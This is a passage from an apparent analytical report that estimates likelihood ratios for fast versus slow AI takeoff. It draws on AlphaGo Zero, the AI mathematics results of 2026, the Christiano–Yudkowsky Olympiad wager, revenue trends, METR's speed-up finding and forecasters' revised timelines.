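- the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability
- the number of researchers and their seniority
- the division of compute among research activities
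- compute's share of all research spending

A rising share of spending on compute could mean that AI is replacing staff or that training runs are getting bigger. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. That figure alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but it could if combined with headcount and how compute is divided. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also recommend using the measures together, and they think companies could report all three fairly easily.

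### The missing experiment

None of these tests or measures varies AI labour and experiment compute separately. In ordinary company data the two rise together, so nobody can tell how much slower progress would have been if only one had grown. The experiments proposed for estimating *r* would vary the compute given to human researchers. A test of takeoff speed should also multiply the AI labour, as full automation would.

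PostTrainBench could be adapted for this purpose. Some runs would use the standard agent and others would use a hundred times as much AI labour, and both kinds would be done with one chip and with ten. The agents would have to run on separate chips from those used for their experiments, because otherwise the extra labour would use up compute that the test is meant to hold fixed.

The next table shows how much research input would grow if only AI labour increased, assuming labour and compute start with equal weight. It uses three values of σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

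| Ease of replacing experiments with thinking | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

With ten times the labour, the first two rows differ so little that noise could hide the difference, but with a hundred times, all three are far apart. To convert benchmark scores into research input, the experimenters would also need runs in which labour and compute rise together.

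If takeoff will be fast, progress should keep rising as AI labour multiplies on a fixed set of chips, whereas if scarce compute will make takeoff slow, progress should soon level off and then rise again when chips are added. By this report's estimate, a hundredfold increase in labour has a 0.7 probability of raising research input more than fivefold under fast takeoff and a 0.35 probability under slow takeoff, a likelihood ratio of 2. If research input rose by less than that, the ratio would be about 0.5. The probability under slow takeoff is as high as 0.35 because takeoff could also be slow if improvements get harder to find over the years, which a ten-hour experiment can't detect.

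Poor coordination could produce the same levelling off as scarce compute. Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* that even millions of AI researchers may achieve less than expected if they can't divide up their work and recombine the results. The experimenters could check this by comparing a hundred agents with one agent that gets a hundred times as many steps on the same chip. If only the group does badly, poor coordination is the cause.

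Cost is not much of an obstacle at this scale. Rank and colleagues estimate that one pass through all 28 combinations costs $600 to $750 for Opus 4.6's work and up to $840 for the chips. All four conditions would therefore cost about $140,000 to $170,000, and three repetitions about half a million dollars. Scaling up is harder because methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. AI companies would have to repeat the experiment with their own agents and much larger budgets before anyone could apply the result to takeoff.

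### Likelihood ratio

By late 2026 AI could do many well-defined research tasks, sometimes better than specialists, but it still made serious mistakes in open-ended work. This report estimates that the probability of this pattern was 0.6 under both fast and slow takeoff. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who began with a 30% probability of fast takeoff would keep it at 30%. Both hypotheses require AI to become good at research first, and neither specifies which parts of research it learns last. The fixed-task pilot could have favoured one hypothesis, but it covered only one task and two models, which is too little evidence to change the ratio.

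## Achievements of narrow systems

In a few fields, AI has gone from well below human experts to far above them. Each case is a small takeoff in one skill, and people have argued since 2017 over how much evidence such cases provide about a general takeoff.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo were first trained on expert human games, and used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. It was superhuman after three days of training and became the strongest version up to then.

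In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, no single AI project could race ahead, because each field requires a lot of accumulated knowledge and many components from specialised companies. Yet one laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero from a few simple parts, and it played better for having discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, and without any self-improvement, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all professionals.

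Hanson replied that rapid progress in narrow fields is not new. Computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at specific tasks, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero is another. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He therefore thought that one more simple tool was hardly evidence about systems as broad as the world economy.

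Each argument rests on an assumption that cannot be tested by looking at Go alone. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that Go is typical, and that a simple method with enough practice would also take AI quickly past people in broader work, such as AI research. Hanson's assumes that broad ability depends on so many separate parts that no single tool makes much difference.

If Yudkowsky's premise is true, this report estimates that such a fast rise in Go had a probability of 0.3 under fast takeoff and 0.1 under slow takeoff, a likelihood ratio of 3. The estimate of 0.3 is not higher because Yudkowsky admits he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its pace. If the premise is false, the probability is perhaps 0.2 under both hypotheses, a ratio of 1. A reader who gives the premise a 10% chance of being true gets overall probabilities of 0.21 under fast takeoff and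 0.19 under slow takeoff, a ratio of 1.1.

Ten per cent is low because a Go program can practise without learning anything from the outside world. Yudkowsky foresaw this objection and wrote that Hanson's side could still hold that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because he thought the world would end if it were false, and wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it. The argument for slow takeoff can rest on the milder assumption that AI can't find out which research ideas work without running experiments that take time and chips.

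Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it then turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Yudkowsky would expect a simple tool to be that versatile. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

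### How often technologies jump

The history of technology gives a rough base rate for sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, chose ways to measure them, and compared each new data point with the earlier trend. It expressed the size of a jump in years. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. The investigation counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of a hundred years or more as large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

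Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, caused all the large and robust jumps.

The 32% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%, which the essay suggests may still be too high.

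The rate of large jumps also depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large and robust jumps per trend per year, which gives a trend a 1% chance of one in any decade. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. For a measure of AI that gets ten new data points a year, this implies a 13% chance in a single year. Many of the historical trends run for centuries with few data points, so neither figure applies directly to AI.

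The two AI trends in the survey were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress. Image recognition did not jump that much in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet had its famous success, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

These figures tell us more about continuity than about speed, because progress can accelerate smoothly without any jump. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. If AI research began to accelerate itself, each new model could likewise fall on a smooth, steepening curve, and a survey of this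 kind would show no jump.

Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to speed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that a jump is often just the start of faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until about 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. But one superconductor doesn't help researchers find the next, so such cases are weak evidence about a feedback loop. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* takes its base rate for speed from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. On their own, these suggest that the next transition could bring an economy that doubles in days or weeks, but there are only two of them.

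Grace also explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft gradually became faster after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When they first did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. AI could similarly improve at research for years and then speed it up abruptly once it can finish whole projects without people. That would resemble the initial jump in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Like the jump in Atlantic speeds, it might be predictable from smooth trends.

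### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a more recent case of a rapid rise. As Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the subject of a wager between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. According to Patel, it took 88 hours. Other results of that year were just as striking:

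- By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, about which polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is very quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.
- On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.
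- Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute a matrix's permanent, a relative of the determinant.
- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the result, an operator on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no nontrivial closed subspace into itself.

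In sixteen months, AI went from solving school competition problems to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. The public capability indices rose at a steady pace during this period, even though the advance in mathematics looks like a fast takeoff. Sixteen months at that pace is about 20 ECI points, so the gap between a gifted student and the best mathematicians is smaller on this scale than many people assumed. AI could cross similar gaps in other fields just as quickly under slow takeoff.

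Checkable answers explain much of the rise. In reinforcement learning, a computer can check the proofs a model attempts if they are written in the programming language Lean. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had verified every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Nobody had to understand the proof before it could be verified, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

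Spending also helped with Navier–Stokes, which cost OpenAI millions of dollars according to an earlier article linked by Williams. If a successful 88-hour run cost $2 million, it could have used about 7,500 chips at $3 per chip-hour, roughly the price paid for PostTrainBench. Human skill mattered too, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

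These results are also far from independent, since two companies produced nearly all of them within about five months. Outsiders can't work out a success rate from famous successes without knowing how many problems the companies tried.

### Whether AI research will follow

Patel regards mathematics as a preview of AI research. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make so much progress in a single year that it would equal the top experts in every field by 2030.

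Patel concedes that AI is better at settling questions than at asking them, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can pose powerful questions or found new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Grinding through thousands of dull conjectures would be far more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies mainly want to know whether a method works, whereas mathematicians want to understand. Patel also argues that AI research benefits from persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since its main ingredient was already known.

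One objection is that AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Cindy Wu argues that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But prediction is an imperfect guide to capability. In 2026, OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply but the capability indices did not.

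Cost is a more serious difference. Checking a proof takes only a computer and some time, but checking a training method requires training a model. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new training data used only small models, and Patel estimates that the chips still cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. Unlike a proof, a small test of a training method can also give a result that doesn't hold at larger scale. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a new design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in training runs of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. An AI that tested thousands of ideas at the smaller size might well discard this one, and each test at the larger size would need 100,000 times the compute.

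The transformer is an unusually favourable example for Patel because its advantage was already large in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models, so a small experiment could have revealed it. Most of the other innovations they tested had much smaller effects, which are harder to detect in a small, noisy experiment.

We can't infer from rapid progress in mathematics how severely limited compute constrains AI research, because mathematics needs few experiments and so largely lacks that constraint. Suppose AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold while the chips available for experiments stay fixed. Output in mathematics could in principle rise a hundredfold. Output in AI research would rise about 13-fold if compute has a weight of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's model, and less than fivefold with Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67.

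### Narrow and broad capabilities

Skill at Go does nothing to improve AI, and skill at mathematics helps only indirectly, but skill at optimising AI systems feeds back into itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide AI capability into two parts. *Narrow* capability is useful for finding better algorithms, while *broad* capability raises output in the wider economy. Only narrow capability appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so a company's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models remained poor at most jobs.

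Whether broad capability speeds up too depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to it. Suppose that whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, but the share of each gain that reaches broad capability falls by 19%. Multiplying 1.15 by 0.81 gives 0.93, so broad capability grows 7% more slowly after each doubling even as algorithmic progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data holds it back in other practical work. They call their clean division between narrow and broad capability a strong simplification. The narrow side might include much of mathematics and coding, and its gains might eventually spread.

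Patel expects gains in narrow domains to spread to others. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, yet it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and the models also became useful in many other fields. Lambert (2026) agrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that AI will surpass people at engineering large chip clusters within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

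Some AI research tasks resemble mathematics more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes an existing model run faster, than with new architectures, where checking takes many. Anthropic's test in which Mythos Preview made training code 52 times as fast is an example of the first kind. Patel cites a broader figure, that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This figure measures the ability that matters most for takeoff more directly than any theorem does, but like other automation figures, it is little evidence about takeoff speed.

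### Likelihood ratio

In 2025 and 2026, AI moved from competition mathematics to famous open problems. This report estimates that the probability of this was 0.5 under fast takeoff and 0.45 under slow takeoff, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The probability is slightly higher under fast takeoff because fast takeoff requires large amounts of AI thinking to keep producing discoveries, and this could have failed in mathematics. The difference is small because easy checking and heavy spending made the results likely either way. Combining this with AlphaGo Zero, which also has a ratio of 1.1, gives a ratio of about 1.2. That would raise a 30% probability of fast takeoff to about 34%.

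## Predictions recorded before the outcome

Anyone who knows a result can easily overestimate how predictable it was. The likelihood ratios in the earlier sections could be biased in this way, because they use probabilities assigned after the event. A forecaster who states a probability beforehand can't adjust it to fit the result. If two forecasters have each stated one for the same outcome, dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio between them.

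However, that division compares two people, and each person's forecast averages over fast takeoff, slow takeoff and everything else that affects the question. To get a ratio between the hypotheses, a forecaster would have to state two probabilities in advance, one assuming fast takeoff and one assuming slow. Hardly anyone does this, but we can work out both probabilities for one famous wager.

### The Olympiad wager

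In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term question on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but noted that such a bet could hardly pay out until just before the world ended.

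Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put 8% on an AI being able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put at least 16% on it, which Christiano treated as 16%. A gold would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or one bit, while no gold would favour Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about an eighth of a bit.

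The conditions left some room for dispute. They came from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition whose rules also required developers to make the AI public before the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a foolish obstacle and stood by his estimate only for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later explained, in a comment reproduced on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that his prediction was specifically about whether an AI built before the Olympiad could win gold at it.

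In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal (Epoch AI, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025). OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that its model had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Neither model was public, so the Grand Challenge's rules would have excluded both. But a comment under Christiano's post reports that the prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won the bit at stake.

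That bit is not necessarily a bit of evidence for fast takeoff, which depends on how likely gold was with and without a hard takeoff. Christiano had written beforehand that if he lost, his probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%. If gold had an overall probability of 8%, that 50% implies a 4% probability of gold with a hard takeoff and 4% of gold without one. Dividing by his starting probabilities gives gold a 13% chance under hard takeoff (0.04 ÷ 0.3) and a 6% chance otherwise (0.04 ÷ 0.7), a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

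He reasoned that a gold would show that AI progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling. He also said the wager was a weak test of trend extrapolation, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and of continuity in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

What happened next fits rather poorly with a sudden effort in a neglected field. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, and OpenAI credited its own result to general methods. Luck also helped, as Epoch AI judges that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had foreseen that an easy set of problems might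 decide the matter, and separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Both models failed to solve it in 2025, but Yudkowsky had given no probability for that outcome, so the two forecasts can't be compared with a likelihood ratio.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also both thought gold unlikely. A commenter who gave it a 30% chance, citing only an intuition that it would be easier than most people expected, beat Yudkowsky by 1.9 to 1, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. The wager mostly rewarded people for expecting AI to succeed at mathematics soon, which is a prediction about timelines rather than takeoff speed.

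### Revenue and output before takeoff

Christiano also used the amount of money AI earns before takeoff as evidence. Suppose that fast takeoff could begin when general AI systems earn anything between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, and that each of the six tenfold steps in this range is equally likely. Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up. If takeoff is fast, the probability of reaching that revenue without a takeoff is four in six. If takeoff is slow, it is nearly certain, because AI would earn tens of trillions a year before growth becomes explosive. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff therefore favours slow takeoff by 3 to 2.

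The argument can be updated only roughly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in late 2025. The table applies two annual growth rates to that figure. The first is threefold, roughly OpenAI's usual pace. The second is eightfold, the annualised rate Todd calculated for the leading companies combined in early 2026.

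| Yearly revenue | Share of the range passed | Ratio favouring slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 33% | 1.5 |
| $20 billion (OpenAI alone, late 2025) | 55% | 2.2 |
| $60 billion (after threefold growth) | 63% | 2.7 |
| $160 billion (after eightfold growth) | 70% | 3.3 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 |

The choice of range matters much more than the exact revenue for 2026, which has little effect because the scale is logarithmic. A critic told Christiano that the fast-takeoff view implies nothing about ordinary AI products, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, so he was not justified in spreading its probability evenly across the range. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that weaker AI will not transform the world first. That expectation implies some ceiling on revenue, which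 they should specify.

The critic's other point is harder to answer. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and software had done some of that work since the 1990s, so no sensible person would have put the ceiling below $1 billion. If the range starts at $10 billion, the ratio falls to 1.4 at $60 billion of revenue and 1.7 at $160 billion, so most of the apparent evidence came from ceilings that nobody believed in.

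Even $100 billion a year in AI sales is less than a thousandth of world output, so sales could double from there without visibly changing output growth.

Rising AI revenue favours Christiano's view that AI will have a large economic impact before takeoff, while AI's small share of economic output is what Yudkowsky would expect. Neither is strong evidence about takeoff speed as defined here, because compute could limit an AI company's research whether it sold a great deal or very little.

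Christiano's expectation could still prove wrong soon. At $100 billion a year, revenue must grow another hundredfold to reach $10 trillion. That would take 2.2 years at eightfold annual growth and more than three at OpenAI's usual pace. In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him why revenue growth was slowing. In the same interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. If it arrives that soon, it will probably come long before AI earns tens of trillions of dollars, and weaker AI will have had much less impact than he expected.

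### The January 2026 list

A record of predictions is better if it specifies in advance which evidence would count and how much. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, written in January 2026 by a participant in Redwood Research's futurism writing programme, does this for returns to research, compute bottlenecks and diminishing returns. The table lists the author's rating of how strong each piece of evidence would be, and the last column compares each item with events since then.

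| Evidence for a software-only takeoff | Strength | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Strong | Untested, because companies are still adding chips |
| A randomised trial or similar study shows that gains from research labour compound | Strong | None. METR's fixed-task pilot compared two models on one task |
| Companies with less compute than rivals keep making up for it with talent | Medium | Partly. Anthropic stayed in front with modest training runs, but its total compute grew quickly |
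| Automated coders bring large gains, and productivity inside companies grows exponentially | Weak | Yes, by the companies' own figures |
| Start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator grow faster and faster | Weak | Unclear, and the wider economy would confound it |
| Academics and export-restricted Chinese companies keep making large algorithmic contributions | Strong | Unclear, because leading companies may have made the same discoveries privately |
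| Methods developed in small experiments also work at large scale | Strong | Mixed. Several important gains appear only at scale |
| Mathematical or conceptual work proves useful for AI | Weak | AI has solved famous problems, with no clear benefit to AI training so far |
| Algorithmic progress hardly slows over the next few years | Weak | No slowdown yet |
| New architectures, training stages and ideas from other fields keep arriving | Weak | Too early, since people often recognise breakthroughs only later |
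| Neuroscience shows that much better learning algorithms exist | Weak | No clear finding |

None of the strong items has clearly happened. Two of them could happen only if somebody ran an experiment or stopped buying chips, so their absence is better evidence of what companies and researchers did than of how takeoff will go.

In the January post, Tadepalli thought that the most immediate sign of high returns would be shorter doubling times at the leading companies, but warned that nobody would know how much of the change came from labour and how much from experiment compute. Ten months later, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions to the report keep outsiders from working out how much came from each. Tadepalli had anticipated such secrecy and argued that future laws should require companies to disclose this kind of evidence.

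A commenter objected that early returns may be almost uninformative, because explosive progress depends on some mental resource that humans can't increase but AI can, such as the ability to learn from far fewer experiments. Returns measured before AI starts to scale that resource come from a different process, they argued, just as data from before 2020 couldn't have shown how quickly COVID-19 would spread. The author replied that early in a takeoff, AIs doing research will probably resemble a large human workforce, so a takeoff is less likely to start if present returns are too low. For someone who accepts the objection, almost every row of the table is neutral.

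### What people expected before METR's result

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled surprised most of the outsiders who had recorded numerical predictions. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a more explicit forecast. Its August model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would multiply the pace of progress by at least 1.7 by November, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's report as implying a multiplier of 1.7.

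Anthropic's own estimate was closer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the company's August risk report with a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. People with the internal data were therefore less surprised than outsiders, and much of the outsiders' surprise reflects their lack of information.

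The size of the miss also depends on whether the comparison includes the effect of extra chips. If Tadepalli is right about that effect, AI labour alone multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

The 4% figure also suggests that hindsight has probably inflated this report's probabilities for METR's finding, which were estimated afterwards at 0.45 under fast takeoff and 0.25 under slow. Someone with Kokotajlo's model who gave fast takeoff an even chance could have given a 1.7-fold speed-up a probability of at most 8% under fast takeoff (0.04 ÷ 0.5). The two events differ, because METR could have reported a large AI effect by mistake. If hindsight inflated both of this report's probabilities by the same factor, their ratio of 1.8 is unaffected, but no recorded forecast shows that it did.

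### Revised opinions and new evidence

Within two weeks of METR's report, several prominent forecasters had changed their minds. The AI Futures Project moved furthest. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed. By 10 November, every author of the new update expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

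In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate for November. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these runs is February 2027. But with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 matches, and a model that assigned the present such a low probability may be wrong about the future in other ways. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which moved the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

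Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is an equally large change. In the Olympiad post, he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25% and said that a gold medal might raise it to 40%. Patel's forecast also changed, largely because of the results in mathematics. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) shortened his own timelines further after listening to Patel's interview with Christiano.

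These experts' revisions add little to the evidence that prompted them. Counting METR's finding once, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, raises a 30% probability of fast takeoff to 44%. Applying the same ratio again for each of three experts who changed their minds because of the finding would raise it to 82%. A revision is new evidence only to the extent that the expert knows something the reader doesn't, or reasons better about the same facts.

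Some revisions may not be responses to the report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that many of these people were catching up on updates they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their acceleration for months. If so, the cluster of dates in November makes the new evidence look stronger than it was. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

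Most of the revisions also concern when AI will take over research. Someone could accept 2027 as the date and still expect a shortage of compute to slow AI progress after that.

Ege Erdil, who led the work on chess engines and now works at Google DeepMind, changed his view much less in response to the same evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, in which AI improves itself through many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, put the chance above 50%. Erdil considers the evidence "not sufficient" for high confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

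The gap between them is smaller than it sounds, because about two or three bits of evidence would bring Erdil to even odds. That is a likelihood ratio of 4 starting from 20%, or 9 starting from 10%. A singularity within three years also requires both early automation and a strong feedback loop. Erdil's median is 2040, so the low probability may reflect doubt about early automation as much as doubt about a fast takeoff.

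### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of a fast takeoff with specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in February 2026 that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. Progress varied widely across individual milestones.

| Milestone | Date or value in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
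|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI multiplies the pace of AI progress by 1.7 | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2026, if METR is right |

The scenario's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. It predicted that in mid-2025 AI agents would struggle to find widespread use as personal assistants, while specialised coding agents would begin to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge both predictions largely correct. In September 2025, an outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put events about one month behind the scenario, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

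The last row reverses an estimate from less than a year earlier. According to Second Thoughts, a blog that disputes the scenario's record, the project's own scoring had put AI's boost to research at only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and colleagues later put it five months ahead of schedule. AI's contribution may have grown that fast in 2026, as a strengthening feedback loop would imply, but the two figures come from different methods, and an error in either could account for much of the change.

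Progress slower than the *AI 2027* scenario is only slight evidence against its forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, which implies an 80% chance of slower progress. Even compared with a rival forecast that was certain of slower progress, the evidence favors the rival by only 1.25 to 1, about a third of a bit.

Other forecasters mostly erred in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, an older forecast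 by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by 200%. That is a fourfold error on a logarithmic scale, and algorithmic progress matters most for a software-driven takeoff. The faster improvement would imply a higher *r* only if research effort had not also grown faster than expected.

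None of these scores tests takeoff itself, which *AI 2027* places in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If events stayed at that pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would therefore take about a year and a half, somewhat longer than fast takeoff as defined here allows.

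### Likelihood ratio

By December 2026, none of the developments that the January list called strong evidence for a software-only takeoff had clearly occurred. This report estimates that the probability of this was 0.75 under fast takeoff and 0.85 under slow takeoff, a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which would lower a 30% probability of fast takeoff to about 27%. High returns to research labour were somewhat more likely to have shown up by now under fast takeoff, but the difference is small because companies kept adding chips and hardly anyone ran the studies that could have revealed such returns. The Olympiad gold and METR's finding are already counted under mathematical results and company measurements, respectively, and revenue has a ratio of about 1 because it bears on prior impact.

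## How auxiliary assumptions absorb contrary evidence

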